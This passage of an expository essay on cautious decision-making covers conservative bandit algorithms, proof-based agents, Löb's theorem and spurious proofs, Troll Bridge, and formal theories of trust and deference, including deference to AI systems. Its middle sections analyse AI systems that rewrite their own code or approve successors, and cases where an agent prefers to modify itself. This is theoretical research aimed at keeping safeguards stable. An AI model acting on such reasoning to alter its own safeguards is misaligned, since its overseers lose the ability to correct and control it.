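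Wu and colleagues' algorithm, Conservative UCB, follows this pattern. In each round it calculates a confidence interval for the value of every option and selects the option with the highest upper limit, which favours options that are either good or little known. It then uses the lower limits to check whether the budget could become negative, and if so, plays the default instead.

This caution adds only modest regret in the long run, where regret is the total reward lost compared with always choosing the best option. Over n rounds with K alternatives, the regret of an ordinary bandit algorithm grows roughly in proportion to √(nK). With rewards between 0 and 1, the constraint adds an amount roughly proportional to K/(αμ₀), which hardly grows with the number of rounds but doubles when α is halved. Wu and colleagues proved that no algorithm can do much better in the worst case.

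A cruder plan is to play the default until the budget could cover any loss an ordinary algorithm might incur. In the worst case this multiplies the regret by about 1/(αμ₀), which is 25 if μ₀ is 0.4 and α is 0.1. In simulations with a default worth 0.5, one option worth 0.6 and three worth 0.4, Conservative UCB eventually did almost as well as the same algorithm without the constraint. It did only slightly worse when it also had to learn the default's value.

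*Improved Algorithms for Conservative Exploration in Bandits* (2020) reports that Conservative UCB often plays the default for a very long time before it starts to explore, partly because it returns to the default whenever its preferred option is too risky, even if it could safely try a different one. *A One-Size-Fits-All Solution to Conservative Bandit Problems* (2020) puts several versions of the problem into one framework, including cases where options share features, so that trying one also gives information about others.

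A percentage floor, like Savochkin's rule, makes sense only on a scale with a meaningful zero, such as revenue. Even then, the constraint protects only a running total. A company can make up for a bad week with revenue it has saved, but a good average cannot make up for a fatal accident. Someone who makes a choice only once also has no earlier rounds in which to build up a budget.

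## Requiring proof before acting, and the problem of trusting a successor

The strictest rule is to leave the default only if the decision maker can prove, from premises she accepts, that the alternative is better. A proof needs no track record, so this rule could in principle settle a choice that arises only once. In the running example, p might be as low as 0.3, so she cannot prove that the alternative is better and keeps the default. If she could assume that p is at least 0.5, it would follow that the alternative is worth at least 50, and she would leave the default.

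In a case this simple, requiring proof leads to the same choice as the inertia rule, because she can prove that the alternative is better exactly when it is better under every prior in her set. In harder cases she may not find a proof in time, and then she keeps the default even though her own premises support leaving it. Researchers have studied the proof requirement by writing it as a computer program. A further difficulty is that the program has to reason about itself when it proves things about its options, because the results depend on what it does.

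### Choosing by searching for proofs

*What a reduction of “could” could look like*, a post on the forum LessWrong, treats both the agent and the world as programs. The world program runs the agent's program and returns a utility, and the agent can read the code of both. The agent then chooses in three steps:

1. It searches through all proofs up to some maximum length and collects every theorem of the form "if the agent does A, the utility is U".
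2. It finds the theorem with the highest U.
3. It does the A in that theorem.

A complete program also needs an instruction for a search that finds nothing, and a cautious designer would make that instruction "keep the default".

In Newcomb's problem, for example, the world program can serve as the predictor by running the agent's code. The agent easily proves that taking both boxes yields $1,000 and that taking only the opaque box yields $1,000,000, so it takes only the opaque box.

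Since the agent will do only one thing, most of these theorems are about actions it never takes. In logic, an "if" statement with a false premise is always true. If an agent keeps the default, then "if the agent leaves, the utility is 0" and "if the agent leaves, the utility is a million" are both true. The algorithm still works because the agent acts on the theorem with the highest U, which makes that theorem's premise true. If the agent could prove that it won't take some other action, it could prove any utility for that action, however high. It would then take the action, and its proof system would be inconsistent.

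### Löb's theorem and spurious proofs

Other ways of writing the program are less robust, and the reason is a theorem that Martin Löb published in 1955. Let T be a consistent proof system that includes ordinary arithmetic, and let □P stand for "T proves P". Then:

if T proves □P → P, then T proves P

*Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022) explains Löb's theorem in terms of trust. A formal system T trusts itself about a statement P if T can prove "if T proves P, then P is true." By Löb's theorem, T can do this only when it can already prove P.

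The theorem follows from Kurt Gödel's result that no consistent system of this kind can prove its own consistency. Suppose T proves □P → P, and add "P is false" to T as an axiom. The enlarged system can now prove that T does not prove P. This is equivalent to proving that "P is false" can be added to T without contradiction, so the enlarged system has proved its own consistency. By Gödel's result it must be inconsistent, which can happen only if T already proves P.

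To see how this can mislead an agent, suppose the default pays 40 and the alternative pays a sure 30. A program searches for a proof of any statement of the form "keeping pays x and leaving pays y" in which y is greater than x. If it finds one it leaves, and otherwise it keeps the default. This looks like a very cautious program. But consider the statement S, "if the agent keeps the default it gets 0, and if it leaves it gets 30". The program can reason as follows:

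- Suppose there is a proof of S. Then the program will find a proof that favours leaving, and it will leave.
- It will then get 30, so the half of S about leaving is true.
- The half about keeping is also true, because its premise is false.
- So if S is provable, S is true.

By Löb's theorem, S is provable. Given enough time to search, the program may find this proof and choose 30 over 40. The proof is valid, and S is true, but only because the agent acts on it. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) describes the same problem with an agent that can take $5 or $10. The agent proves that taking the $10 would get it nothing, so it takes the $5.

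The three-step algorithm avoids the trap because it would also find the easy proof that keeping the default yields 40. The "chicken rule" also protects against the trap: if an agent proves that it will not take some action, it takes that action at once. An agent that follows this rule can therefore never prove that it will not take an action, unless its logic is inconsistent. In the example, S and "keeping the default yields 40" together imply that the agent doesn't keep the default, so a consistent agent with the chicken rule cannot prove S.

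Demski and Garrabrant point out that making the agent uncertain about its own action is not enough. For instance, an agent might believe that it would take the $10 only if its hardware had failed, and so expect taking the $10 to go badly.

### A refusal that does not depend on the default

The chicken rule has its own problem, which Abram Demski describes in the post *Troll Bridge*, crediting the results to Sam Eisenstat. An agent wants to cross a bridge, but a troll will blow it up if the agent crosses for a bad reason. In the simplest version, a bad reason means that the agent's logic is inconsistent. The agent reasons in Peano arithmetic, a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers.

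| Action | Logic consistent | Logic inconsistent |
|---|---|---|
| Cross | 10 | −10 |
| Stay | 0 | 0 |

Almost all mathematicians believe that Peano arithmetic is consistent, so crossing would pay 10. An agent that takes the action with the highest provable utility nevertheless stays. Let C be the statement "if the agent crosses, it gets −10". The agent can reason as follows:

1. Suppose it has a proof of C and crosses anyway.
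2. It can easily prove that staying pays 0, so it would cross only if it also had a proof that crossing pays at least 0.
3. The two proofs about crossing together imply that it does not cross. But it does cross, and the logic can confirm this by tracing the program, so the logic is inconsistent.
4. The troll therefore blows up the bridge, and crossing pays −10.

So if C is provable, C is true, and by Löb's theorem C is provable. The agent now has proofs that crossing yields −10 and that staying yields 0, so it stays.

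The agent refuses to cross because it has a proof against crossing, not because its default is cautious. The program may contain an instruction to stay if the search finds nothing, but it never reaches that instruction, because it can always prove that staying yields 0. If the instruction were "cross" instead, the agent would still stay. Someone who saw only the refusal could mistake it for a failure to find a proof in favour of crossing, and wrongly expect a longer search or a bolder default to change the outcome.

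Demski objects to the agent's certainty that the bridge would have blown up. He does not object to its decision not to cross, since an agent that acts only on proof can never establish that its own logic is consistent. One reader replied that the reasoning sounds sane, because an agent that crosses must have proved its own consistency, and only an inconsistent system can do that. Demski compared the reasoning to that of a chess player who sees that moving her queen into danger forces checkmate in four moves, but rejects the move. She reasons that only poor players expose their queens, and that a poor player would bungle the next four moves. Demski says this is circular, because she calls the move bad on the grounds that she would then play badly, and expects to play badly only because the move is bad.

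The error is easier to see when the agent uses probabilities. Suppose it gives a probability of zero to anything it can disprove, takes any action it has given a probability of zero, and otherwise maximises expected utility, staying if there is a tie. The troll blows up the bridge only if the agent crosses because it had given crossing a probability of zero. An agent that weighs risks should be willing to cross if it thinks an explosion is unlikely. But by a similar argument, this agent concludes that crossing has a utility of −10, and it refuses. It would refuse even if the explosion reduced utility by only a millionth of a unit.

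Experience does not necessarily help. Demski describes an agent that learns over many rounds and sometimes explores at random. It may cross safely for a long time, collecting 10 per crossing, until it finds the proof and stops crossing.

*Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries* (2020) presents the two problems as a dilemma about what an agent should do with a proof that it will take a certain action. An agent that always complies can be misled by spurious proofs, while one that is willing to defy the proof is open to problems like Troll Bridge. Demski thinks it possible that Troll Bridge is too hard and that agents will have to remain vulnerable to it, but he does not expect such cases to be common.

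### Approving a successor

The same theorem causes trouble when an agent must decide whether to let another agent act. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff studied this problem at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI* (2013). They considered an AI system that builds its own successor, but the argument applies to any principal who insists on proof.

Suppose the principal and the delegate use the same proof system T and want to achieve the same goal G. Each of them takes an action only after proving that it will achieve G. The principal will hand over the decision only if she can prove that the delegate's action, whatever it is, will achieve G. She knows that if the delegate takes an action b, then T proves "b achieves G". To conclude that b really does achieve G, she needs

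□(b achieves G) → (b achieves G)

for every b that the delegate might take. By Löb's theorem, T proves this only for those actions where it already proves "b achieves G". So she cannot rely on the fact that the delegate will have a proof. She has to be able to prove the result herself for each action, and when she can't, she keeps the default. This is the Löbian obstacle. It arises even though the delegate shares her aims and reasons exactly as she does.

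In the running example she can avoid this problem. If the delegate always observes the state correctly, she has only two cases to check. Delegating is then worth 40 + 60p, which is at least 58 for every p from 0.3 to 0.7, so she can prove that it is worth more than 40. But this works only because she can list the delegate's actions in advance. If the delegate had to deal with thousands of situations she had never thought about, she could not check them one by one.

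People often delegate because the delegate can choose better actions than they can. Someone who asks a grandmaster to finish her game of chess expects to do better than she would alone, but she cannot predict the grandmaster's moves. If she could, she would not need the help. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's Vingean principle, named after the science fiction writer Vernor Vinge, is that a theory of trust must let the principal trust a delegate because of its general properties, without predicting its particular actions. *MIRI's New report* (2015) introduces a paper by Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares on this problem for AI systems whose later versions may be far more intelligent than the first.

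A principal can approve a delegate that uses a weaker proof system, as long as her own system can prove that everything the weaker one proves is true. But that delegate could then approve only a successor with an even weaker system. In a long line of successors, each would be able to prove less than the one before.

The obstacle also affects the best-known design for a machine that improves itself only on proof. Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, describes a program that starts with an ordinary problem-solving method and a set of axioms about its own code, its hardware and its utility function. It keeps this code until it finds a proof that a particular rewrite would be useful. The rewrite can replace any part of the program, including the part that searches for proofs. As Schmidhuber explains in *Simple Algorithmic Principles of Discovery, Subjective Beauty, Selective Attention, Curiosity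 & Creativity* (2007), the proof must show that rewriting now is better than continuing to look for other rewrites, not just that the new code is better than the old.

According to a MIRI paper quoted in a comment on *An Introduction to Löb's Theorem in MIRI Research*, the obstacle also applies to Gödel machines. Proving that a new proof searcher will make only good changes requires the kind of trust that Löb's theorem rules out. Schmidhuber correctly argues that if no rewrite is provably useful, humans will not find a provably useful one either. But humans often adopt improvements on evidence well short of proof, and a Gödel machine would have to forgo such improvements.

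Hibbard (2014), in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, doubts that proof provides as much safety as it appears to. An agent that proves something about its environment has to assume a prior over possible environments, and if the prior is arbitrary, the proof is no more reliable than a statistical estimate. In the running example, the proof that the alternative is worth at least 50 is only as reliable as the premise that p is at least 0.5.

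### Changing the logic

Some authors try to remove the obstacle by changing the logic. Weaver (2013), in *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness*, adds a notion of what a system may assert, distinct from what it can prove. He also lets the second agent think but not act, so the first agent only has to endorse particular conclusions. For a self-modifying machine, this could mean that it is not allowed to change some parts of its code.

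*Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) weakens the rules for belief and knowledge until Löb's theorem no longer follows. The agents it describes have consistent beliefs and strong evidence for them, but do not always know whether they know something. *Escaping the Löbian Obstacle*, another LessWrong post, denies that the obstacle is a real problem and appeals to the agent's belief about its logic as a whole. A commenter objected that the original proofs seem to still work, unchanged, even if the agent has such a belief.

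Even when Löb's theorem does not apply, the principal needs a reason to think that the delegate will choose well before trusting it. Stuart Armstrong noted in 2013 that the theorem fails for agents that reason with probabilities, but did not prove that such agents would trust their successors.

### Trust as having no wish to modify

*Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) defines a principal as trusting a delegate if, given the opportunity, she would not prefer to modify it. Whether she trusts it depends on which modifications are possible. This kind of trust differs from total trust, which concerns whether she would adopt the delegate's estimates as her own.

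Suppose the principal in the running example thinks the good state has a probability of 0.5, and the delegate takes the alternative only when it observes that state. If its observations are correct 80% of the time, she trusts the delegate, because she would act on them the same way and so would not want to change either response. If they are correct only 55% of the time, she would ignore them, as she would a test of that accuracy, and would prefer that the delegate always take the alternative, so she does not trust it as it is.

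The delegate can also be the same agent at a later time. Demski and colleagues say that a set of properties "tiles" if an agent that has them is not motivated to change them, and they want an AI system's safeguards to tile. The definition also covers a person deciding whether to trust an AI system, and an AI system that is content to let people make their own decisions.

An ordinary expected-utility maximiser does not always trust its later self. In counterfactual mugging, a perfect predictor tosses a fair coin. It asks the agent for $10 if the coin lands heads, and pays the agent $100 if the coin lands tails, but only if the agent would have paid after heads. Before the toss, a policy of paying is worth $45 on average. But an agent that updates on seeing heads has nothing to gain by paying, so it refuses. Before the toss, the agent would therefore modify itself to pay, if it could.

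Updateless decision theory (UDT), which Wei Dai proposed in 2009, removes this conflict. An updateless agent asks what it would have wanted to commit to before seeing the coin, so it pays the $10. It evaluates everything with its original prior, even after seeing the coin.

Dai proposed two versions. A policy is a complete list of the agent's responses to every possible observation. UDT 1.1 considers whole policies and adopts the one with the highest expected utility. UDT 1.0 considers one response at a time, picking the action with the highest expected utility for the present observation while remaining uncertain about its other responses:

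UDT 1.1: choose the policy π that maximises E(u | my policy is π)

UDT 1.0: on observing o, choose the action a that maximises E(u | I do a on observing o)

An agent using UDT 1.0 can fail to coordinate with itself. Suppose it must press either a green or a red button on each of two turns, and it knows which turn it is on but can't remember what it pressed before. It gets $10 if it presses green both times, $5 if it presses red both times, and nothing otherwise. If it thinks there is an 80% chance that it presses red on the other turn, it expects $4 from red and $2 from green, so it presses red. An agent using UDT 1.1 compares whole policies, so it presses green both times.

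### The three theorems

Demski and colleagues establish trust for UDT 1.1 by proving that the agent never strictly prefers to modify itself (Theorem 1). They assume "policy fairness", meaning that the agent's utility depends on its outward behaviour and not on whether it got there by modifying itself. For every policy that involves self-modification, another policy produces the same behaviour without it and is therefore just as good. The agent may still be indifferent between the two, so a designer who wants it to leave itself alone would need to add a rule for ties.

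The authors do not find this result satisfying, because UDT 1.1 meets the definition but not the Vingean principle. It makes one decision that covers every situation, so there is no later decision for it to trust.

UDT 1.0 makes each decision separately, but it might want to modify itself to escape traps like the one with the buttons. Theorem 2 excludes those traps by assuming that if a policy is at least as good as the agent's own, the agent also judges each of that policy's actions, considered individually, to be at least as good as its own. Under this assumption and policy fairness, UDT 1.0 never strictly prefers to modify itself. But Demski and colleagues admit that the agent then trusts itself because of "a bold and unjustifiable assumption" that its decisions are good.

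Theorem 3 reaches the same conclusion from five assumptions that require the agent to reason about how it decides:

- **Limited self-modification.** Each modification changes the agent's response to exactly one other observation, and cannot force a further modification.
- **Fine-grained fairness.** Modifying itself is worth exactly as much as pretending to do so, if the agent's other response is already the one that the modification would have forced.
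- **Faith in joint argmax.** The agent considers every pair of actions, one for now and one for the other observation, and takes the value of the best pair. If it leaves the other action to be whichever one belongs to the best pair, without knowing which that is, it must expect to do at least as well.
- **Action coordination.** The agent is certain that the best action for the other observation, judged on its own, is also the one that belongs to the best pair in which the present action is not a self-modification.
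- **Knowledge of the decision procedure.** The agent is certain that it follows UDT 1.0, although it need not know what it will do.

The proof compares two options for the agent: modifying itself, or leaving its other response alone. Fine-grained fairness implies that a modification is worth as much as one particular pair of actions, and so no more than the best pair. Faith in joint argmax implies that the agent can do at least as well by leaving the other action to be whichever one belongs to the best pair. Action coordination implies that UDT 1.0 would choose that action anyway, and the agent knows that it follows UDT 1.0, so it doesn't need to force the choice. Some action that leaves the agent unmodified is therefore at least as good as any modification.

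This comes much closer to the Vingean principle, because the agent trusts its other decision without knowing what it will be. But Demski and colleagues call faith in joint argmax "rather strong". An agent could know that its procedure picks the best action and still be unsure how good that action will be. The assumption requires the agent's estimate of the action's value to be at least as high as if it had already worked out which action is best. They compare this to knowing how good one's next chess move will be before knowing what the move is, and regard it as almost a violation of the Vingean principle. Someone who hands her game to a grandmaster expects good moves without knowing exactly how good they will be.

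Suppose the agent's best estimates for two later actions are 60 and 50. It has not yet worked out which one its procedure will pick, and thinks there is a 30% chance that the procedure will mistakenly pick the action worth 50. It then values leaving the choice to the procedure at 57, so it would prefer to modify itself to take the action worth 60. Faith in joint argmax rules out this kind of doubt about its own procedure.

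The paper acknowledges that the limit on self-modification is also severe, and predicts that it can be weakened but not removed, especially for agents that learn. An agent cannot learn from experience whether a permanent change to itself was a good idea, because it will never have seen all the consequences.

### Uncertainty about calculations

These difficulties arise because an agent with limited time is uncertain about the results of its own calculations. Demski and colleagues call this computational uncertainty. Standard probability theory does not allow for it, so they start from logical induction, a theory Scott Garrabrant and colleagues published in 2016. Logical induction requires only that no bettor with limited computing power can exploit the agent's beliefs without limit.

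Logical induction is hard to combine with UDT. An updateless agent relies on its earliest beliefs, and a logical inductor's earliest beliefs can be almost anything, because it has done little computation by then. Demski and colleagues want an agent that acts on its later, better beliefs unless it has a good reason not to.

They illustrate this with another version of counterfactual mugging, in which the coin is biased and the agent sees some practice tosses first. If the predictor considers only what the agent would have done after seeing those same tosses, the agent should use them to estimate the bias, and pay if it thinks the chance of heads is below 10/11. If the predictor instead averages over all the tosses the agent might have seen, the agent should ignore the ones it saw and pay. Nobody has yet shown how to get similar behaviour from an agent that is uncertain about its calculations.

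It is also unclear what such an agent observes. Its beliefs change as it thinks, even when nothing new happens in the world, so a policy has to cover every state of belief it might reach. A full description of such a state is too long for the agent to assign it a probability at the time. Eisenstat has proposed a way around this, but the agent would still need sensible beliefs about the consequences of each possible response. The paper offers only conjectures about how to ensure that.

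An unsigned follow-up, *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, weakens the assumption that the authors found too strong. It lets the agent underestimate its other decision and proves that the agent's preference for modifying itself can be no larger than that underestimate. In the example above, the agent undervalued its procedure by 3, so by its own estimate it would gain at most 3 from modifying itself. The follow-up also gives conditions under which the average error shrinks to zero for an agent that repeatedly faces the same kind of choice and learns from the results.

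Those conditions are still demanding. One version requires the agent's responses to different observations to be independent in a certain sense. Another drops this requirement but guarantees the best result only within a restricted set of situations. A third requires the agent to keep trying every combination of actions, though less and less often, which is impossible for an agent that chooses only once. Each modification can still change only one response. Even if the average error shrinks to zero, an occasional error may be large, which could be enough to make the agent prefer a change it cannot undo.

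## When a delegate's judgement should replace one's own

A principal who doesn't insist on proof can value delegation by its expected utility, as she would any other option. The delegate in the running example observes the state correctly with probability q. We assume for now that he shares the principal's aims and takes the alternative only when his observation indicates the good state.

### How accurate the delegate must be

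Delegating yields an average of 100q + 40(1 − q), or 40 + 60q, in the good state and 40q in the bad one. Weighting these by the chances of the two states gives the value of delegating:

p(40 + 60q) + (1 − p)(40q) = 40p + 40q + 20pq

The value of delegating rises with p, so delegating is hardest to justify over the default at p = 0.3. It is then worth 12 + 46q, which is more than the default's 40 once q is above about 0.61. Delegating is hardest to justify over the alternative at p = 0.7, where she has most to lose from a delegate who mistakenly keeps the default. Delegating is worth 28 + 54q there and the alternative is worth 70, so q has to be above about 0.78.

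| Option | Value at p = 0.3 | Value at p = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Default | 40 | 40 |
| Alternative | 30 | 70 |
| Delegate, q = 0.5 | 35 | 55 |
| Delegate, q = 0.7 | 44.2 | 65.8 |
| Delegate, q = 0.8 | 48.8 | 71.2 |

At each threshold, the delegate's observation would be just enough to change the mind of the committee member who is hardest to persuade. With q at 0.61, observing the good state raises a probability from 0.3 to the break-even chance of 0.4. With q at 0.78, observing the bad state lowers a probability from 0.7 to 0.4.

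At an accuracy of 0.7, the inertia rule lets her leave the default by delegating, but not by taking the alternative herself. She can show that a delegate who checks the state first will gain more than he loses at every probability in her range, even though she cannot show that the alternative is better than the default or which state is more likely. She cannot rank delegating against taking the alternative herself, because delegating is worth more at p = 0.3 and less at p = 0.7. At an accuracy of 0.8, delegating beats both the default and the alternative.

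All this requires her to know q. If she knows only that it lies between 0.5 and 0.9, delegating might be worth as little as 35, and she would keep the default under both the inertia rule and maxmin. If she instead minimised her largest possible regret, she would still delegate, because that regret is 15 if she delegates, about 23 if she takes the alternative and about 37 if she keeps the default.

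### Reflection, and experts who doubt themselves

The number q describes the delegate's skill at one task. Philosophers have asked the broader question of what it takes to treat someone as an expert, so that his opinions replace one's own. The most natural answer is a principle called reflection. A principal reflects an expert if, on learning his probabilities, she adopts them:

π(A | P = ρ) = ρ(A) for every event A

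Here π is her own probability function, P is the expert's (whatever it turns out to be), and ρ is one the expert might have. If she learns that he puts the chance of rain at 70%, she does too.

Reflection fails when experts are even slightly unsure of their own expertise, as Dorst, Levinstein and colleagues (2021) explain in *Deference Done Better*. Suppose a patient wants to follow the expert, meaning whichever of two doctors, Ana and Ben, has better judgement about her case. She thinks each is equally likely to be the expert. Ana is 90% sure that she is, and Ben is 80% sure that he is. If the patient learns that the expert's opinions are Ana's, she knows that Ana is the expert. But reflection also requires her to adopt Ana's opinions, including the 10% chance that Ana is not the expert, so she would have to doubt something she knows. Yet slight self-doubt in an expert seems a poor reason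 to stop listening to her.

A popular repair to the principle is for the patient to adopt the opinions the expert would have after learning that he is the expert. This removes the contradiction, but it allows her to defer to people nobody should follow. Suppose each doctor were 80% sure that the other was the better one. Either doctor would be certain of the truth once told it, so the patient could satisfy the repaired principle. But if she let the expert bet on which doctor was better, he would always bet on the wrong one, so she would do better by guessing.

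### Total trust and handing over decisions

Under the definition Dorst and colleagues propose, a principal defers to an expert if, for any decision she might face, she expects to do at least as well by letting him choose for her as by choosing any option herself. They liken this to giving him power of attorney. He chooses using his own probabilities but her utilities, so the definition assumes that he shares her aims.

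They prove that she defers in this sense exactly when she totally trusts him, meaning that

E_π[X | E(X) ≥ t] ≥ t for every quantity X and every number t

where E(X) is the expert's estimate of X and E_π is hers. If she learns that he values a gamble at 60 or more, she must value it at 60 or more herself. She need not settle on his exact figure. The same condition applied to −X implies that when he values something at no more than t, so does she. The patient totally trusts the expert when Ana and Ben are 90% and 80% sure of themselves, because whichever of them is the expert is closer to the truth than her own 50%.

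The reason the theorem holds is easiest to see with two options, X and Y. Leaving ties aside, the expert picks X when he estimates X − Y to be above zero. If the principal totally trusts him, then on learning this she also estimates X − Y at zero or more, so she has no reason to prefer Y. The same is true in reverse when he picks Y. Letting him choose is therefore at least as good as always taking X or always taking Y.

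With more options the proof is longer, because a self-doubting expert may be unsure what "the expert" will choose. Suppose the principal would do better with some fixed option than by following the expert. Dorst and colleagues show that there must then be an option that some possible expert rates above the policy of following the expert, whoever he turns out to be. They consider the largest such advantage. When the principal learns that the expert sees an advantage that large, she can tell that following him means taking that option. She therefore estimates the advantage at zero, which is lower than his estimate, so she does not totally trust him.

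For the other direction, suppose total trust fails. For example, suppose she would value a gamble at only 50 after learning that the expert values it at 60 or more. Suppose also that the choice is between the gamble and a sure 59, and that the expert never values the gamble at between 59 and 60. If he decides for her, he takes the gamble whenever he values it at 60 or more, and in those cases she expects 50 instead of 59. In all other cases she gets 59 anyway. She would rather take the 59 herself, so there is at least one decision she would not hand over.

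A weaker principle, which covers only the probabilities of events, is not enough, although Dorst had earlier conjectured that it would be. A computer search found a counterexample in which the principal gives three states probabilities of 0.17, 0.56 and 0.27, and a gamble pays 29, −3 and −13 in those states. She meets the weaker principle and expects to lose 0.26 on the gamble. But it has a positive expected value under all three opinions she thinks the expert might hold, so he would certainly accept it for her.

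That example breaks a general condition for total trust, which is that the principal's opinions must be an average of the ones she thinks the expert might have. If she puts the chance of the good state at 0.5, she can't totally trust a delegate who she is sure will put it at 0.6 or higher. Dorst and colleagues add a condition on the expert's self-doubt. Each possible expert's opinions must be an average of the other possible experts' opinions and the opinions he would hold if he learned that he was the expert. His self-doubt may therefore move his opinions only towards those of the others.

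The theorem assumes finitely many possible states. In *Deference and Infinite Frames*, Weatherson (2026) shows that it does not hold in general when there are infinitely many. He also gives a small example in which a delegate with more evidence makes worse choices. In it, a bet pays 3, 9 or −6 in three equally likely states, and refusing it pays nothing.

| State | Payoff of the bet | States the first delegate considers possible | States the second delegate considers possible |
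|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 1 and 3 | 1, 2 and 3 |
| 2 | 9 | 2 | 2 and 3 |
| 3 | −6 | 3 | 3 |

The first delegate always knows at least as much as the second, but he earns less. In state 1, he can't tell whether the state is 1 or 3, so he compares a gain of 3 with a loss of 6 and refuses the bet. He overlooks that he would have known if the state were 3, so his uncertainty shows that it must be 1. He earns an average of 3, while the second delegate accepts in states 1 and 2 and earns an average of 4. A principal who judges delegates only by how much evidence they have will pick the wrong one here, though either is better than accepting the bet every time, which earns an average of 2.

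### Total trust and expected accuracy

A principal might want to hand over decisions because she expects the expert's estimates to be more accurate than hers. Dorst and colleagues prove that expecting this under every reasonable measure of accuracy is equivalent to total trust. They count a measure as reasonable if everyone expects her own estimate to score better than any other fixed number, so nobody expects to gain by misreporting what she believes.

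An example they credit to Richard Pettigrew shows that one measure alone is not enough. In a simplified form, the principal gives an event a 20% chance. The expert will be certain of the event if it is going to happen, and will otherwise give it a 40% chance. She expects his squared error to be 0.128 and her own to be 0.16, so by that measure she expects him to be the better forecaster. Suppose she is then offered a bet that costs 30 and pays 100 if the event happens. The expert would always accept, because his probability is never below 40%, but she would expect to lose 10 if she followed him. The decision to bet depends only on whether an estimate is above or below 30%, so a measure that gave most of its weight to that boundary would favour her own estimate.

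The equivalence also holds for a single quantity. A person can totally trust a weather forecaster about next week's rainfall, and expect the forecaster's estimate to be more accurate than their own, without trusting the forecaster about anything else.

### Trust on a single question

Most expertise is limited in this way. The blog post *Local Trust* gives an example of a forecaster, Alice, who only ever puts the chance of rain at 100%, 75%, 25% or 0%. The principal believes the following about her forecasts:

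| Alice's forecast | How often she gives it | Chance of rain when she does |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1/15 | 100% |
| 75% | 1/3 | 70% |
| 25% | 2/5 | 25% |
| 0% | 1/5 | 0% |

Before hearing Alice's forecast, the principal puts the chance of rain at 40%. If she hears 75%, she moves to 70%, so she does not reflect Alice. But if she learns only that the forecast is at least 75%, it could also be 100%, and her probability becomes exactly 75%. Her probability is also at least as high as the cut-off in the other cases, so she totally trusts Alice about rain.

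The principal would therefore let Alice bet for her, even when Alice's overconfidence matters. One such bet wins 28 if it rains and loses 72 if it doesn't, so it is worth accepting only if the chance of rain is above 72%. On her own, the principal would refuse it and get nothing. Alice would accept it after a forecast of 75% or 100%. Accepting after a 75% forecast is a mistake in the principal's view and loses her about 0.7 on average, but accepting after a 100% forecast gains her about 1.9. Letting Alice decide is therefore worth 1.2 overall.

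The principal would do even better by hearing the forecast before deciding and accepting only if it is 100%, which gives an average of about 1.9. Alice's probabilities are better than the principal's initial ones, but the principal's probabilities after hearing the forecast are better than both. The principal therefore does not reflect Alice, since she would then have nothing to add to the forecast.

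When there are only two options, as in this bet, the argument above shows that total trust in the expert about rain is enough for handing over the decision. For choices among more options that depend on one question, Dorst and colleagues proved that anyone willing to hand over every such decision totally trusts the expert about that question. They conjectured the converse but did not prove it.

### Handing over one decision without total trust

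Total trust covers every decision, so it is a stronger condition than a principal needs when she has a single decision to hand over. Suppose the delegate in the running example observes the state with 80% accuracy but treats his observation as infallible. When he observes the good state, he puts its probability at 100%. If p is 0.5, a principal who hears this puts it at only 80%, so she doesn't totally trust him, even on this one question.

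Delegating is still right. She values the alternative at 80 after a good observation and at 20 after a bad one, as she would with a free test of the same accuracy. Since the default is worth 40, she would make the same choices as the delegate, and delegating is worth 60.

His overconfidence would matter with a different default. If the default were worth 90, he would still give it up after a good observation for an alternative she values at 80. Delegating would be worth 85, so she should keep the default. If the default were worth 10, he would keep it after a bad observation, even though she values the alternative at 20. Delegating would then be worth 45, less than the 50 she would get by always choosing the alternative. For any default between 20 and 80, she does better by delegating. She doesn't need to know how confident he is, as long as she knows that his confidence won't lead him to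 choose wrongly between these two options.

Total trust is even harder to achieve with a set of priors. Suppose a second delegate has the same accuracy but is not overconfident. He starts from a probability of 0.5 and updates correctly, so he reports either 80% or 20%. A committee member who started at 0.3 would move only to 63% on hearing 80%, and one who started at 0.7 would come down only to 37% on hearing 20%. Only the member at 0.5 totally trusts him. Yet all of them would let him choose, because at an accuracy of 0.8 delegating beats both the default and the alternative under every prior in the set. Requiring every member to totally trust a delegate would therefore rule out a handover that the inertia rule permits.

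### Using the delegate's view as evidence

If the delegate can report his opinion before anyone acts, the principal can treat it as evidence and still make the decision herself. By Good's theorem, free evidence never lowers her expected utility if she uses it correctly. She could do whatever the delegate would have done, so his advice is worth at least as much to her as a handover. With the overconfident delegate and a default worth 90, a handover would leave her 5 worse off, but she can hear his report and keep the default.

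Some philosophers argue that an authority's view should replace one's own reasons instead of being added to them. Linda Zagzebski has defended this position, called preemptionism, partly with the track-record argument. According to this argument, if someone is more reliable than you, mixing your judgement with theirs makes you less reliable than just following them.

In the running example, let p be 0.5 and the delegate's accuracy 0.8, and suppose the principal also has an independent observation that is correct 60% of the time. If he reports the good state and she observes the bad one, the chance of the good state is 73%. If he reports the bad state and she observes the good one, it is 27%. The first figure is above the break-even chance of 40% and the second is below it, so she should follow his report whatever she observes. If she overruled him whenever they disagreed, she would in effect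 be acting on her observation alone, and her expected utility would fall from 60 to 50.

Her observation is useful only if it is more than about 73% accurate. If it is 75% accurate, she should take the alternative when she observes the good state, even if he reports the bad one, but this raises her expected utility only from 60 to 60.5. Combining the evidence is therefore best in principle, as preemptionism's critics argue, but here the possible gain is tiny compared with the loss from giving her own view too much weight. A principal who knows she tends to overrate her own judgement has a good reason to follow the delegate.

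She also has to know whether he has already used her evidence. If he saw what she saw, counting it again would distort her conclusion. If she wrongly assumes that he saw it, she throws it away. Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, thinks the second mistake is especially likely with AI systems, because their reasoning is opaque and a strong record encourages users to think that a system has considered everything. Lange proposes that a user should treat such a system's output as one reason among others, and should withhold or reconsider deference in four situations:

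- the question lies outside the area in which the system has been validated;
- there is evidence of systematic bias or recurring errors;
- a comparably reliable person or system disagrees;
- the user has evidence that the system plausibly did not consider.

Otherwise the user defers to the system. In practice this is close to preemptionism with a list of exceptions, and the list does not specify how much weight to give the system when an exception applies. Lange also argues that weighing the output keeps users' skills from fading. The paper offers arguments but no measurements for this claim about people's behaviour.

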